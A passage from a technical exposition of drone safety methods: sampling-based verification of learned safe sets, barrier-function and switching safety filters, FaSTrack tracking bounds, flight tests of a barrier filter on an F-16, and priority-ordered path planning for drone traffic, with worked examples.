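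The DeepReach result is not typical of the method. Jang and Xiao gave the networks the training budget they had used for rooms of about one-ninth the area, where the crash rate was between 0.1% and 0.3%. But the 0.7% figure did not show that the training had been inadequate. Jang and Xiao's own network crashed in 0.025% of flights in the large rooms. Over the full set of large rooms, about 0.4% of its flights that started within half a metre of a sphere ended in a crash, roughly 20 times its overall rate there.

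The choice of denominator can also make an error look small. For the quadrotor at the gate, Feng and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.14%, which is the share of failing states that the network labels safe. About 95% of random states fail, and the network labels only 3.7% of all states safe. These figures imply that roughly 3.6% of the states it labels safe lead to failure, which is the relevant rate for a drone relying on the label.

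Finally, a thin slice of a space with many variables has almost no effect on an average over the whole space, so a learned safe set can score well on average and still be wrong in that slice. Drones that all fly at one height and speed would spend their whole flight in such a slice. In the 40-variable problem, the 2025 version of DeepReach had the best overall scores in Lee and colleagues' comparison, with 0.25% of its supposedly safe states failing. Lee and colleagues also examined 100 two-dimensional slices. The network's boundary had the wrong number of separate curves in 72 of them, and the network produced no boundary in nine. Their own method got the number wrong in 27 slices and always produced a boundary, but 3% of its supposedly safe states failed.

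### Testing a finished set by sampling

An engineer can bound the fraction of unsafe states in a learned safe set without knowing how the network produced it. The engineer fixes the set and the controller, draws $N$ states independently from the set, and simulates a flight from each. Suppose all $N$ flights are safe. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the set were unsafe, each flight would have been safe with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $N$ would have been safe with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

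To bound the unsafe fraction by 0.1% with a confidence of $1-10^{-6}$, the engineer needs

$$(1-0.001)^N \le 10^{-6}, \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 10^{6}}{-\ln 0.999} \approx 13{,}808.6,$$

so 13,809 safe flights are enough. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the calculation. Extra confidence is cheap, since $1-10^{-12}$ takes only twice as many flights. A smaller unsafe fraction is expensive, since a bound of one in ten million takes about 138 million flights.

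The result bounds the fraction of states that are unsafe under the sampling distribution, but doesn't certify each state. Suppose the set contains an unsafe pocket that covers one-thirtieth of the range of each of three variables, or one part in 27,000 of the whole. A test with 13,809 uniform samples would miss it about 60% of the time. The bound would still hold, because the pocket is much smaller than 0.1% of the set. But if a busy delivery route passes through the pocket, every drone on that route enters an unsafe state. Drawing the samples from expected traffic would help, as long as the traffic didn't change afterwards.

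The test result also depends on how the wind is simulated. If a learned adversary generates the gusts, the test covers only that adversary, and a stronger one might still cause a crash. The test therefore gives a weaker guarantee than an exact Hamilton-Jacobi solution.

The test also requires the set to be fixed before the engineer draws the samples. In practice some flights usually fail, and the engineer then wants to shrink the set. *Scenario optimisation* provides a bound for a choice made from the samples themselves. The engineer looks at all the sampled states that led to a crash, finds the highest value that the network gave to any of them, and keeps only the states above that value. Smith and colleagues give the number of samples that is sufficient for a convex problem with $d$ adjustable quantities:

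$$N \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\beta + d\right),$$

where $1-\beta$ is the confidence. Here the only adjustable quantity is the cut-off value, so $d = 1$. Jang and Xiao chose $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which gives their 75,683 simulated flights.

In the large rooms, some crashes started from states to which the DeepReach networks gave high values, so the cut-off had to rise until the remaining set covered only 4% of the states, compared with 78% for Jang and Xiao's network. The test could detect these errors because it simulated flights that followed the networks' own commands. Even the grid solutions for the Dubins car needed a small cut-off, since following them in discrete time steps caused collisions in 0.09% of flights.

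A single unusual crash can therefore remove most of a useful set. One remedy is to allow a few failures and draw more samples. With one failure allowed, the fixed-set test above needs about 16,700 flights instead of 13,809 for the same bound and confidence.

*Conformal prediction* reaches a similar result by ranking scores. The engineer gives each simulated flight a score, which is the network's value at the starting state if the flight crashes and minus infinity if it doesn't. If the engineer has 999 scores and draws one more state from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks (setting ties aside), so the chance that it is higher than all the others is at most one in 1,000. If the highest of the 999 scores is the cut-off, the chance that a new state is above it and leads to a crash is therefore at most one in 1,000. Using the fifth-highest score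 keeps more states and raises the limit to five in 1,000.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an average over possible samples of 999 flights, and an unlucky sample gives a worse cut-off. An engineer who wants a guarantee for the particular flights simulated must add a confidence level, as scenario optimisation does. Feng and colleagues use a verification method of this kind to measure how much of each learned set can be kept with a failure rate of at most 1%. For the quadrotor at the gate, the part kept from their own method's set covered 3.65% of the state space, and no part of the two competing methods' sets passed.

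### A coarse certificate refined in flight

Applying one cutoff value to a whole safe set treats every region as if it were as bad as the worst one. Smith and colleagues instead compute a cautious certificate before flight and enlarge it locally during flight.

For the first stage, they draw many pairs of neighbouring starting states and apply the same controls to both states in each pair. At every time step they record the largest distance within any pair. To check a new state, they simulate one flight from it and subtract an allowance for this distance from every margin along the way. If a flight passes an obstacle with 1.5 metres to spare and neighbouring flights had drifted up to 0.4 metres apart by then, the certified margin is 1.1 metres. The state passes if the flight still reaches the goal with all its margins positive.

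Smith and colleagues state that, with high confidence, this procedure wrongly certifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs. But their proof bounds the drift at each time step separately, and a flight is covered only if the bounds hold at every step. Treating the bound at each step as a separate adjustable quantity fixes this but takes more samples. For 50 steps, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and confidence $1-10^{-6}$, their formula then gives about 12,800 pairs instead of about 3,000.

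The second stage begins when the drone leaves the certified region. The method finds the nearest point on the region's edge, draws states from a ball around that point and simulates a flight from each. If any flight fails, the method shrinks the ball to exclude the nearest failure and draws a new batch. It accepts the ball once every flight in a batch succeeds. Smith and colleagues treat only this last batch as the test and leave a guarantee for the complete procedure to future work. However, if the method allows up to ten batches, the chance of accepting a bad ball is at most ten times the chance with a single batch.

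The drone follows the learned policy whenever it is inside the original region or an accepted ball. Otherwise, a model-based controller steers it towards the nearest certified region. Smith and colleagues report that in simulated drone racing with 12 state variables, a drone controlled this way overtook an opponent safely more often than one using the methods they compared it with.

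## Safety filters and tracking bounds, and their tests on real aircraft

A *safety filter* applies a drone's computed safe set in flight. It checks each command from the drone's ordinary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, against the safe set, then passes the command on, corrects it or replaces it.

### Switching at the boundary

The simplest filter does nothing until the drone reaches the edge of the safe set, and then applies the best avoiding control:

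$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{ref}} & \text{if } V(z) > 0,\\ u^*(z) & \text{if } V(z)\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the proposed command and $u^*$ is the control that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian. Engineers call this filter *least restrictive* because it overrides the ordinary controller only when necessary for safety.

The filter's weakness is that it switches repeatedly between full braking and full acceleration if the ordinary controller keeps accelerating towards danger. Suppose the braking drone has brakes of 5 metres per second squared, gusts of up to 1 and $V = x - v^2/8$, and a pilot holds full acceleration towards the wall. When the drone is 12.5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, the filter takes over and brakes fully. The calculation allowed for an adverse gust, but in calm air the brakes deliver the full 5, so $V$ rises at 2.5 metres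 per second. The filter then hands control back, the pilot accelerates, $V$ falls at 22.5 metres per second, and the filter brakes again. The drone spends about nine-tenths of the time braking fully and the rest accelerating fully.

This rapid switching is called *chattering*. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) add in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that the switching rule is sensitive to errors in the computed slopes of $V$, which determine the avoiding control.

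A real controller also acts only at intervals. If the filter checks $V$ ten times a second, the pilot's acceleration and a gust towards the wall can together lower $V$ by about 2.6 metres between checks. At this speed, the filter therefore has to switch while $V$ is still at least that large, well before the theoretical edge.

### Limiting how fast the margin may fall

A smoother filter acts earlier and more gently, letting the safety margin shrink more and more slowly as it gets smaller. The idea comes from *control barrier functions*, which are functions of the state that are positive inside a safe region and that some available control can always keep from falling too fast. Finding such a function is hard. The drone's distance from the wall doesn't work, because braking takes time to reduce the speed at which the drone approaches the wall. A drone 5 metres from the wall and approaching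 at 10 metres per second can't stop in time, even though its distance is still positive.

Choi and colleagues get the function from a reachability computation. Their *control barrier-value function* (CBVF) is

$$B(t,z) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t\le s\le 0}\ e^{k(s-t)}\, l(\zeta(s)),$$

which differs from $V$ only in the weight $e^{k(s-t)}$ on later margins. The weight is always positive, so it can't change the sign of a margin, and $B$ identifies the same safe set as $V$. With $k=0$ the two functions are identical. $B$ also satisfies nearly the same equation:

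$$\min\big\{\,D_tB + H(z,\nabla B) + kB,\ \ l - B\,\big\} = 0.$$

In flight, the filter solves a small optimisation at each step. It looks for the command closest to the proposed one that keeps $B$ from falling too fast in the worst wind:

$$\min_{u}\ |u - u_{\text{ref}}|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_tB + \min_d\ \nabla B\cdot f(z,u,d) + kB \ \ge\ 0,$$

with $u$ inside its limits. The inequality means that $B$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-kt}$. At the edge of the safe set $B$ is zero, so it may not fall at all. When the control and disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, this is a *quadratic program*, a kind of problem that an onboard computer can solve many times a second.

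For the braking drone, the settled $V$ can serve as the barrier. Substituting its slopes and the worst gust into the inequality gives

$$u \ \ge\ 5 - \frac{4kV}{|v|}.$$

With $k=1$ per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the filter does not restrict the pilot beyond 37.5 metres from the wall. At 25 metres the pilot may coast but not accelerate, at 17.5 metres the drone has to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and at 12.5 metres it has to brake fully. With $k=5$ the restriction begins only at 17.5 metres. Increasing $k$ leaves the pilot free for longer, but it makes the final correction more abrupt and the filter more like the switching one.

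The rate $k$ used in the filter should be larger than the one used to compute the function. Choi and colleagues' proof shows that where $B$ is below $l$, even the best control meets the inequality only with equality, so a filter with the same $k$ leaves the pilot no slack there. The braking example avoids this by computing $V$ with $k=0$ and filtering with $k=1$.

Choi and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation. In a problem with one position and one speed, they tried rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the vehicle reached its target only with 0.5. A Dubins car steered more smoothly around an obstacle with the new filter than with the switching one. In another test, a filter that required safety forever kept the car safe but prevented it from reaching its goal, while one that required safety only up to a fixed time let it reach the goal. The shorter guarantee suits a walking robot that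 needs to be safe only until its next step, but not a drone that keeps flying after it reaches its goal.

The optimisation is also guaranteed to have a solution only where $B$ is differentiable. $B$ has a crease in front of a round obstacle, where dodging left and right are equally good, and the engineer has to use some other rule to pick a direction there.

### A guaranteed distance from the plan

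Both filters need a value function computed for the obstacles the drone will meet. But a drone flying through an unfamiliar street discovers obstacles as it goes, and recomputing the function for a detailed model may take hours. In *FaSTrack*, Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) instead compute how far the drone can stray from its plan, which doesn't depend on the obstacles.

The method uses two models. A simple *planning model*, often just a point moving at a limited speed, lets a computer replan quickly enough to do it in flight. A detailed *tracking model* describes how the drone actually moves. The computation treats tracking as a chase, with the drone as the pursuer and the planned point as the evader, and assumes that wind helps the evader. A real planner doesn't try to escape from its drone, but assuming this worst case gives a bound that holds for every plan, including those not yet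 made.

Let $r$ be the drone's state relative to the plan, and let $l(r)$ now measure the distance between them. The drone wants to keep the largest distance small, so

$$V(r) = \sup_{\text{plan, wind}}\ \inf_{u(\cdot)}\ \max_{s\ge 0}\ l(r(s)),$$

where the plan and the wind respond to the drone's control without knowing its future. Over a finite horizon, $V$ solves

$$\max\Big\{\,D_tV + \min_u\ \max_{w,d}\ \nabla V\cdot g(r,u,w,d),\ \ l - V\,\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(0,r) = l(r),$$

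where $w$ is the plan's control and $g$ gives the relative dynamics. The smallest value that $V$ takes anywhere, $E$, is the *tracking error bound*, and the set that matters is

$$\Omega = \{\,r : V(r) \le E\,\}.$$

A drone in $\Omega$ can stay there because it has a control under which the distance never exceeds $E$. At any later time under that control, the largest distance still to come is also at most $E$, so the drone is still in $\Omega$. As in a least-restrictive filter, the drone may use any controller inside the set but must apply the control that attains the minimum in the equation when it reaches the edge.

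A one-dimensional case shows where the bound comes from. The plan moves along a street at up to 2 metres per second and can reverse instantly. The drone has the same controls and gusts as before, so its guaranteed acceleration is 4 metres per second squared. If the plan keeps moving right, the drone must eventually match its speed or fall behind without limit. When the plan then reverses, their relative speed is 4 metres per second, and their relative position changes by $4^2/(2\times 4) = 2$ metres before the drone matches the plan's new velocity. The drone minimises its largest error by trailing the plan by 1 metre before the reversal, so that it ends up 1 metre away on the other side. The bound is therefore 1 metre. In general it is $W^2/A$, for a plan with top speed $W$ and a drone with guaranteed acceleration $A$, so doubling the plan's speed quadruples the bound.

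$\Omega$ limits the drone's speed as well as its position. A drone exactly on the plan but moving at 2 metres per second is outside $\Omega$, because a reversal would carry it 2 metres away. This affects replanning because Herbert and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, moves the planned point to the drone's own position after every step. Their proof doesn't cover this unless the drone is stationary. The longer journal version, *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), starts the plan so that the vehicle is already within the bound, as the proof requires.

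The computer enlarges every obstacle by $E$ as soon as a sensor detects it, and the planner keeps its planned point outside the enlarged obstacles. The same bound can be used to decide how much airspace to reserve around a planned route. For some pairs of models, the drone can't keep up with the planning model and $V$ never converges. Chen and colleagues then compute a bound that grows by a known amount with time, which still covers a plan of limited duration. Their example is an eight-variable quadrotor following a planning model that has momentum.

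### A ten-variable quadrotor and a three-variable plan

Herbert and colleagues demonstrated the method on the ten-variable quadrotor model described earlier. The planned point was described by its three position variables and could move at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction. The quadrotor could tilt by up to 10 degrees, and the wind could add up to 0.1 metres per second to its velocity along each axis. The computed tracking bound was 0.81 metres in each direction.

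The formula for the one-dimensional drone would give only about 0.2 metres with these speeds and this tilt. Most of the difference is probably because a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and in this model the tilt takes more than half a second to follow a command. A simpler model would have left out this delay and given a bound that was too small.

In the simulated flight, the quadrotor crossed a space with obstacles it could sense only within 2 metres. The planner, a *rapidly exploring random tree*, joined short random segments into a path and started again whenever a new part of an obstacle came into range. Each cycle took about 25 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the drone's controller acted every 100 milliseconds. The drone always stayed inside the box around its plan, and the box never touched an obstacle.

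Herbert and colleagues also calculate that the sensor must reach twice the bound plus the farthest the plan can move in one step. Here that is about 1.7 metres, within the sensor's 2-metre range. The planner can't pass between two obstacles less than 1.62 metres apart, however small the drone is.

The simulation supports the method, but it models a wind of only 0.1 metres per second, which would be barely noticeable indoors, and a planned speed slower than a walk. The 0.81-metre bound therefore doesn't carry over to a delivery drone in a street. Stronger wind and a faster planned speed would both increase the bound, and at some point the obstacles enlarged by that margin would block the street.

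One way to limit this drawback is to fly fast in the open and slowly near obstacles. *Planning, Fast and Slow* (2018), by David Fridovich-Keil, Sylvia Herbert and others, presents a version of FaSTrack that switches between planners in flight. They tested it in simulation and on a small Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor. In the one-dimensional example, halving the plan's top speed to 1 metre per second cuts the bound from 1 metre to 25 centimetres. But the drone may still be a metre from the plan when it switches to the slower planner, so the method has to allow for the change before it relies on the smaller bound. The Crazyflie flights showed that a real quadrotor can run the method, but they didn't test it at the scale of outdoor traffic or in outdoor weather.

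### When the wind is stronger than the model allows

Like the safe set, the tracking bound depends on disturbance limits the engineer chooses before the flight. In the one-dimensional example, if gusts accelerate the drone at 2 metres per second squared instead of 1, the tracking bound rises from 1 metre to 1.33 metres, so a drone that allows only a 1-metre margin around obstacles could hit one.

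Engineers usually address this by measuring the disturbance in flight. The drone compares its measured acceleration with the acceleration its model predicts, and treats the difference as the disturbance. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that uses these measurements to estimate the disturbance at every state, with a standard deviation that is small where there are many measurements nearby and large where there are none. The engineer can then set the disturbance limits at each state to the estimate plus or minus, say, three standard deviations, and recompute $V$.

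Suppose the braking drone's measurements show a steady push of 0.2 metres per second squared towards the wall, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worst push within three standard deviations is then 0.5, instead of the original 1. This raises the drone's guaranteed braking to 4.5 metres per second squared and cuts its stopping distance from 10 metres per second from 12.5 to 11.1 metres. If the measurements had put the worst push above 1, the stopping distance would have grown.

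In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), Jaime Fisac, Anayo Akametalu and others describe flying a system of this kind on a Hummingbird quadrotor. The quadrotor started without a good controller and learned one by *policy gradient*, a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly adjusts the controller's parameters in the direction that improves its results. A controller that is still learning may issue any command, which makes it a demanding test of a filter. The reachability computation modeled the quadrotor simply as a point mass and used the estimated disturbance to account for what the model left out. The quadrotor learned to fly without crashing.

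Their filter intervenes when the drone nears the edge of the safe set, and when new measurements reduce confidence in the model behind it. The second kind of intervention works because the guarantee can also apply to a smaller safe set. If the disturbance stays within its limits at every state where $V = 10$, then $V$ can't fall below 10, whatever the wind does closer to the wall. A drone that measures rougher air than expected near a wall can therefore treat $V = 10$ as its edge and keep at least 10 metres away. During one flight the researchers introduced a strong outside disturbance, and the quadrotor retreated from it safely.

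This works well against a disturbance that the drone meets gradually, but less well against a sudden change. Suppose the gusts double, as in the earlier example, when the braking drone is already at the edge of its safe set, 12.5 metres from the wall. It now needs 16.7 metres to stop, so in the worst case it cannot avoid the wall. If it also takes half a second to notice the change, it needs to be 21.7 metres away when the gusts begin. Retreat works only from states that are also safe under the new disturbance, and a drone that makes full use of its original safe set may be outside those states when the change comes.

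A bound of three standard deviations covers about 99.7% of cases at a single state if the estimate's assumptions are right, but a flight passes through many states, so the chance of exceeding the bound somewhere is higher. A Gaussian process also usually assumes that the disturbance varies smoothly from state to state. That assumption may fail for wind at the corner of a building, and it certainly fails for a broken propeller.

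### Barrier functions on an F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues report testing their safety filter, Guardrails, on the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024. They believe these were the first flights of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Guardrails belongs to the same family as the CBVF filter but doesn't solve a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which would take too much computation for their eight-variable model.

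Guardrails relies instead on one prepared escape, a level turn through 180 degrees. At each moment it simulates that turn from the aircraft's current state and records the smallest safety margin along the way, $h$. It then mixes the pilot's command with the escape command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{escape}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max\{0,\,h\}}.$$

The pilot flies normally far from any limit, where $\lambda$ is close to zero. At the edge, $\lambda$ is 1 and the escape manoeuvre takes over. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply control passes from one to the other. A reachability computation would consider every manoeuvre against every allowed wind. Guardrails considers only one manoeuvre, so it may turn the aircraft away from states that a better one could handle. Its model also leaves out wind, so its guarantee doesn't cover gusts.

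The tests consisted of 14 scenarios in five flights. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. In others, the pilot flew towards a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace, and kept rolling towards it after the filter had turned the aircraft parallel to it. The last tests combined the geofence, the floor and a limit on acceleration, and in one of them the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break the limits. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or left the allowed altitude range.

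Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 tests as successes, but the measurements show small violations. The filter was supposed to keep the force on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 times gravity, and the measured force went past these limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced the limits by capping the command. In the model, the force follows the command with a simple lag and can't overshoot, so capping the command guarantees that the force stays within the limits. The real control surfaces and actuators respond in a more complicated way, so the proof, though correct for the model, didn't guarantee that the aircraft would stay within them.

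The violations did no harm here, and Singletary and colleagues suggest a margin on the command or a better actuator model. But the same kind of error could bring a drone too close to another that it was passing at the minimum permitted distance. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because $\lambda$ kept rising and falling. This is a milder form of the behaviour that makes switching filters unpleasant, and it occurred even though this filter blends its commands. A sharper handover would have reduced the bobbing, but the researchers preferred to leave the pilot more control.

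The same group had earlier tested the method outdoors on a quadrotor, which stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a geofence. The quadrotor is closer in size to a delivery drone than a jet is. Wind also matters more at that size, since 10 metres per second is a small fraction of a jet's speed but may equal a drone's.

### What a few flights can show

If the 14 scenarios were independent random samples of normal flying, 14 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. They weren't random samples, and in one respect they were more informative, because a pilot who tries to break the limits comes closer to the worst case than ordinary flying does. But this was true only of the pilot's commands, since nobody could produce the worst possible wind or make the sensors fail at a bad moment.

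Flights are better at exposing errors that recur. The F-16's overshoot appeared in several tests, and a few seconds of data were enough to show that the actuator model was too simple. A flight also yields thousands of comparisons between predicted and measured acceleration, so an engineer can soon tell whether the assumed disturbance is roughly right for that day's weather. Those comparisons are much less useful for estimating the disturbance on a stormy day or in a street with different buildings.

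Testing for rare failures takes far more flying. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in a million fails, an operator would need about 3 million flights without a failure. At the 33,000 deliveries a day estimated earlier, that would take three months, and the operator would have to restart the count after any significant change to the drone or its controller.

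## Planning drones in order of priority

A tracking bound gives the room one drone needs around its plan, but in traffic the obstacles include other drones with their own plans. If every drone's best route depends on all the others, a computer has to solve for all the routes together. For 50 drones with three variables each, that requires a 150-variable grid, which is impossible to compute.

*Sequential path planning* (SPP) avoids this by ranking the drones. Each drone plans around those ranked above it and ignores those ranked below, so the first plans as if it were alone. *Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems* (Chen, Fisac and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which the same group later renamed sequential trajectory planning. The method's safety proof holds for any number of drones.

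### An equation with moving obstacles

Each drone has a starting state, a goal and a scheduled arrival time, which we can call time 0. Let $l(z) \le 0$ mark the goal. Let $g(t,z) \le 0$ mark the states that are forbidden at time $t$, which include buildings and the danger zones of all higher-ranked drones. With several obstacles, $g$ is the smallest of the signed distances to them. Fisac and colleagues' theory of reach-avoid problems then supplies the equation:

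$$\max\Big\{\, \min\{\, D_tV + H(z,\nabla V),\ \ l - V \,\},\ \ -g - V \,\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(0,z) = \max\{\,l(z),\ -g(0,z)\,\},$$

$$H(z,p) = \min_u\ \max_d\ \ p\cdot f(z,u,d).$$

(The 2014 paper defines $g$ with the opposite sign and leaves out the disturbance.) One backward step of $\Delta$ seconds on a grid shows what the two operations do:

$$V_{\text{new}}(z) = \max\big\{\, -g(t,z),\ \ \min\{\, l(z),\ V(z) + \Delta\,H(z,\nabla V) \,\} \,\big\}.$$

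The inner minimum makes $V$ low if the drone is at its goal now or can get there later. The outer maximum makes $V$ positive inside an obstacle, where $-g$ is positive, however close the goal is. The states with $V \le 0$ form the reach-avoid set, from which the drone can arrive safely and on time.

The solution also determines how the drone should fly and when it should leave. As before, the best control attains the minimum in $H$. The *latest departure time* is the last moment at which the drone's starting state is in the reach-avoid set. The solver works backwards from the arrival time, so it finds this moment when the growing set first touches the starting state.

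Suppose a drone can fly along a street at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second and must reach a goal 600 metres away by time 0. If the street is empty, it can leave as late as $-60$ seconds. Now suppose a higher-ranked drone crosses the street, and its danger zone covers the stretch between 150 and 250 metres from the goal from $-30$ to $-10$ seconds. As the solver works backwards from time 0, the set of positions from which the first drone can safely reach the goal on time grows by 10 metres per second until it meets the danger zone, 150 metres from the goal, at $-15$ seconds. It starts growing again at $-30$ seconds and takes another 45 seconds to reach the drone's starting point, so the drone must leave by $-75$ seconds. If it leaves then and flies at full speed, it gets past the crossing just as the danger zone appears and reaches its goal 15 seconds early.

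Chen and colleagues' four-drone example shows the same effect. The drones, modeled as Dubins cars with speed 1 and a maximum turn rate of 1, cross a small area with buildings in the middle. The third and fourth drones were due at times 0.4 and 0.6 but arrived at 0.34 and 0.31, because if they had left later, higher-ranked drones would have been in their way and made them late. At one point all four drones were close together, but none was inside another's danger zone.

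### The algorithm and its proof

For each drone, from the highest rank to the lowest, the computer performs four steps:

1. It combines the buildings and the danger zones of all higher-ranked drones into $g$. For the first drone, $g$ contains only the buildings.
2. It solves the equation backwards from the scheduled arrival until the reach-avoid set contains the drone's starting state, which gives the latest departure time.
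3. It simulates the flight from that moment with the best control and records the path.
4. It adds the danger zone around this path, moment by moment, to the obstacles for all lower-ranked drones.

The result is a set of reservations in space and time. *Provably Safe and Robust Drone Routing via Sequential Path Planning* (Chen, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) explains that two drones may follow the same route at different times or different routes at the same time.

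Planning in order of priority keeps every pair of drones from coming too close. When the drone ranked seventh plans its path, for example, its obstacles include the third drone's danger zone at each moment, and the equation allows only paths that stay out of every obstacle until arrival. The same argument applies to all 1,225 pairs among 50 drones, and in each pair only the lower-ranked drone has to avoid the other. A drone can avoid all the higher-ranked drones in one calculation because they follow known paths and don't react to it.

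The argument covers each drone from departure to arrival. Before and after that, the drone must be outside the shared airspace, for instance on the ground.

Each drone needs its own grid, covering only that drone's state variables. At 100 points per variable, 50 three-variable drones require 50 grids of a million points instead of one grid of $10^{300}$ points, and a fifty-first drone adds one more grid. This is why Chen and colleagues describe the computation as linear in the number of aircraft. It is linear only if the planning horizons stay about the same. When many drones want to arrive together, the lowest-ranked have to leave much earlier, and the solver must work further back in time for each of them.

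A finished plan is also easy to check. Without wind, every path is a definite curve, so a computer can measure the distance between each pair of drones at closely spaced moments. This would catch a conflict missed during planning because of numerical error on the grid, and it takes much less computation than the planning itself.

### Three ways to allow for wind

In wind, a drone can't commit to an exact path. A lower-ranked drone must then avoid every place where a higher-ranked one might be, and working out those places depends on what it knows about how the other drone flies. *Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2016) proposes three methods that make different assumptions about that knowledge.

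Under *centralised control*, an authority makes each drone follow its computed best control at all times. The computer uses this rule when planning for lower-ranked drones, so only the wind is uncertain. Starting from the higher-ranked drone's departure, it calculates a forward reachable set, which contains every state the wind could take that drone to under the rule. The reserved airspace is every position within the danger distance of that set.

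Under *least-restrictive control*, the only information available for planning lower-ranked drones is that the higher-ranked drone will arrive safely and on time. The higher-ranked drone may use any control until it reaches the edge of its reach-avoid set, where it must switch to the best control. At any moment it could therefore be in any state that it could have reached since departure (the forward set) and from which it can still arrive on time (the backward set). The reservation is the overlap of these two sets, again widened by the danger distance.

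Under *robust trajectory tracking*, the drone shares a planned path and must stay within a tracking bound of it, given by the kind of set $\Omega$ described in the previous section. The drone's reservation stays the same size throughout the flight and moves with the planned point.

The difference in size can be large. For example, suppose a drone can fly at up to 10 metres per second and turn instantly, and its goal is 540 metres away in winds of up to 1 metre per second. It can count on 9 metres per second towards the goal, so it must leave 60 seconds before it is due. After 30 seconds, a drone under centralised control is within 30 metres of the point 300 metres along the straight line. Under least-restrictive control, it could be up to 130 metres to either side of the line, because a helpful wind may have given it time for a detour. With robust tracking and a bound of 5 metres, it is within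 5 metres of its planned point. The danger distance is added in each case.

Robust tracking needs the least airspace in this example, but it restricts the drone in other ways. The drone has to keep some speed and turning ability in reserve to correct for the wind, so the planned path can't use its full performance. The set $\Omega$ also changes the planning problem for the drone itself. Write $\Omega_i$ for the set belonging to drone $i$, $\mathcal G_i(t)$ for its obstacles and $\mathcal L_i$ for its goal. The planner replaces the obstacles and the goal with

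$$\tilde{\mathcal G}_i(t) = \mathcal G_i(t) + \Omega_i, \qquad \tilde{\mathcal L}_i = \{\, z : z + \Omega_i \subseteq \mathcal L_i \,\},$$

where the plus sign means adding every possible deviation to every point. The obstacles grow to cover the tracking error, as in FaSTrack. The goal shrinks because the drone must be inside the real goal wherever it is around its planned point. If the danger distance is 20 metres and two drones each have a bound of 5 metres, their planned points must stay 30 metres apart. A landing area 15 metres in radius becomes a target of 10 metres, and one smaller than 5 metres becomes impossible to plan for.

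Bansal and colleagues compared the methods on four drones with speeds between 0.5 and 1 and the same scheduled arrival time, in winds of up to 0.1. The table shows how long before that time each drone had to leave.

| Method | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.94 | 2.04 |
| Least-restrictive control | 1.35 | 1.97 | 2.66 | 3.39 |
| Robust trajectory tracking | 1.61 | 3.16 | 3.57 | 2.47 |

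Drones 1 and 2 have mirror-image routes, as do drones 3 and 4, so the differences within each pair come from the ranking. Under centralised control, the lower rank barely disadvantages the second drone. Under least-restrictive control, the second drone has to leave 46% earlier than the first, because waiting for the first drone to pass, or getting out of its way early, takes less time than flying around such a large reservation.

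Robust tracking makes even the first drone leave earlier. In this test it limited the planned speed to 0.75, and its tracking bound of 0.075 cut the goal's radius from 0.1 to 0.025. Flying straight to the smaller goal at the lower speed takes about 1.59 time units, nearly all of the 1.61.

Bansal and colleagues recommend robust tracking when no drone has a strong claim to priority, because higher-ranked drones give up some performance and lower-ranked ones may benefit. The table only partly supports this. The fourth drone left later than under least-restrictive control, but the second and third had to leave earlier than under either alternative, and the four departures taken together were earliest under robust tracking. A comparison of four drones under one set of speed limits doesn't establish which method is generally better.

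Centralised control gives the best departure times where an authority can dictate every drone's controller. Least-restrictive control suits operators who won't reveal or standardise their controllers, but it needs much more airspace. Robust tracking is the easiest to put into practice, since the reservation doesn't change size, but $\Omega$ is manageable to compute only if the drone's deviation from its plan evolves independently of where it is. Operators can also use a different method for each drone.

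### Making room for an intruder

All three methods assume that every aircraft takes part. An *intruder* is one that doesn't, either because it is hostile or because its pilot doesn't know about the scheme. A drone that swerves to avoid an intruder leaves its reserved airspace and may force others to swerve too. *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder* (Chen, Bansal and colleagues, 2016) extends the guarantee to this case. It assumes that at most one intruder affects the drones at a time, and that the intruder is gone after a fixed number of seconds, perhaps because someone forces it to leave the drones' altitude. It also assumes that the engineer knows at least an upper limit on how fast the intruder can fly and turn.

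The drone avoids the intruder by using the solution to the two-aircraft game described earlier, switching to the best avoiding control at the edge of the unsafe set. Making sure that this manoeuvre doesn't cause a collision with another drone is harder, and the planner does it by leaving extra room in two places. It enlarges each higher-ranked drone's reservation to include everywhere that drone could go while avoiding the intruder. It then keeps the lower-ranked drone far enough from the enlarged reservation that none of its own avoiding manoeuvres can take it inside.

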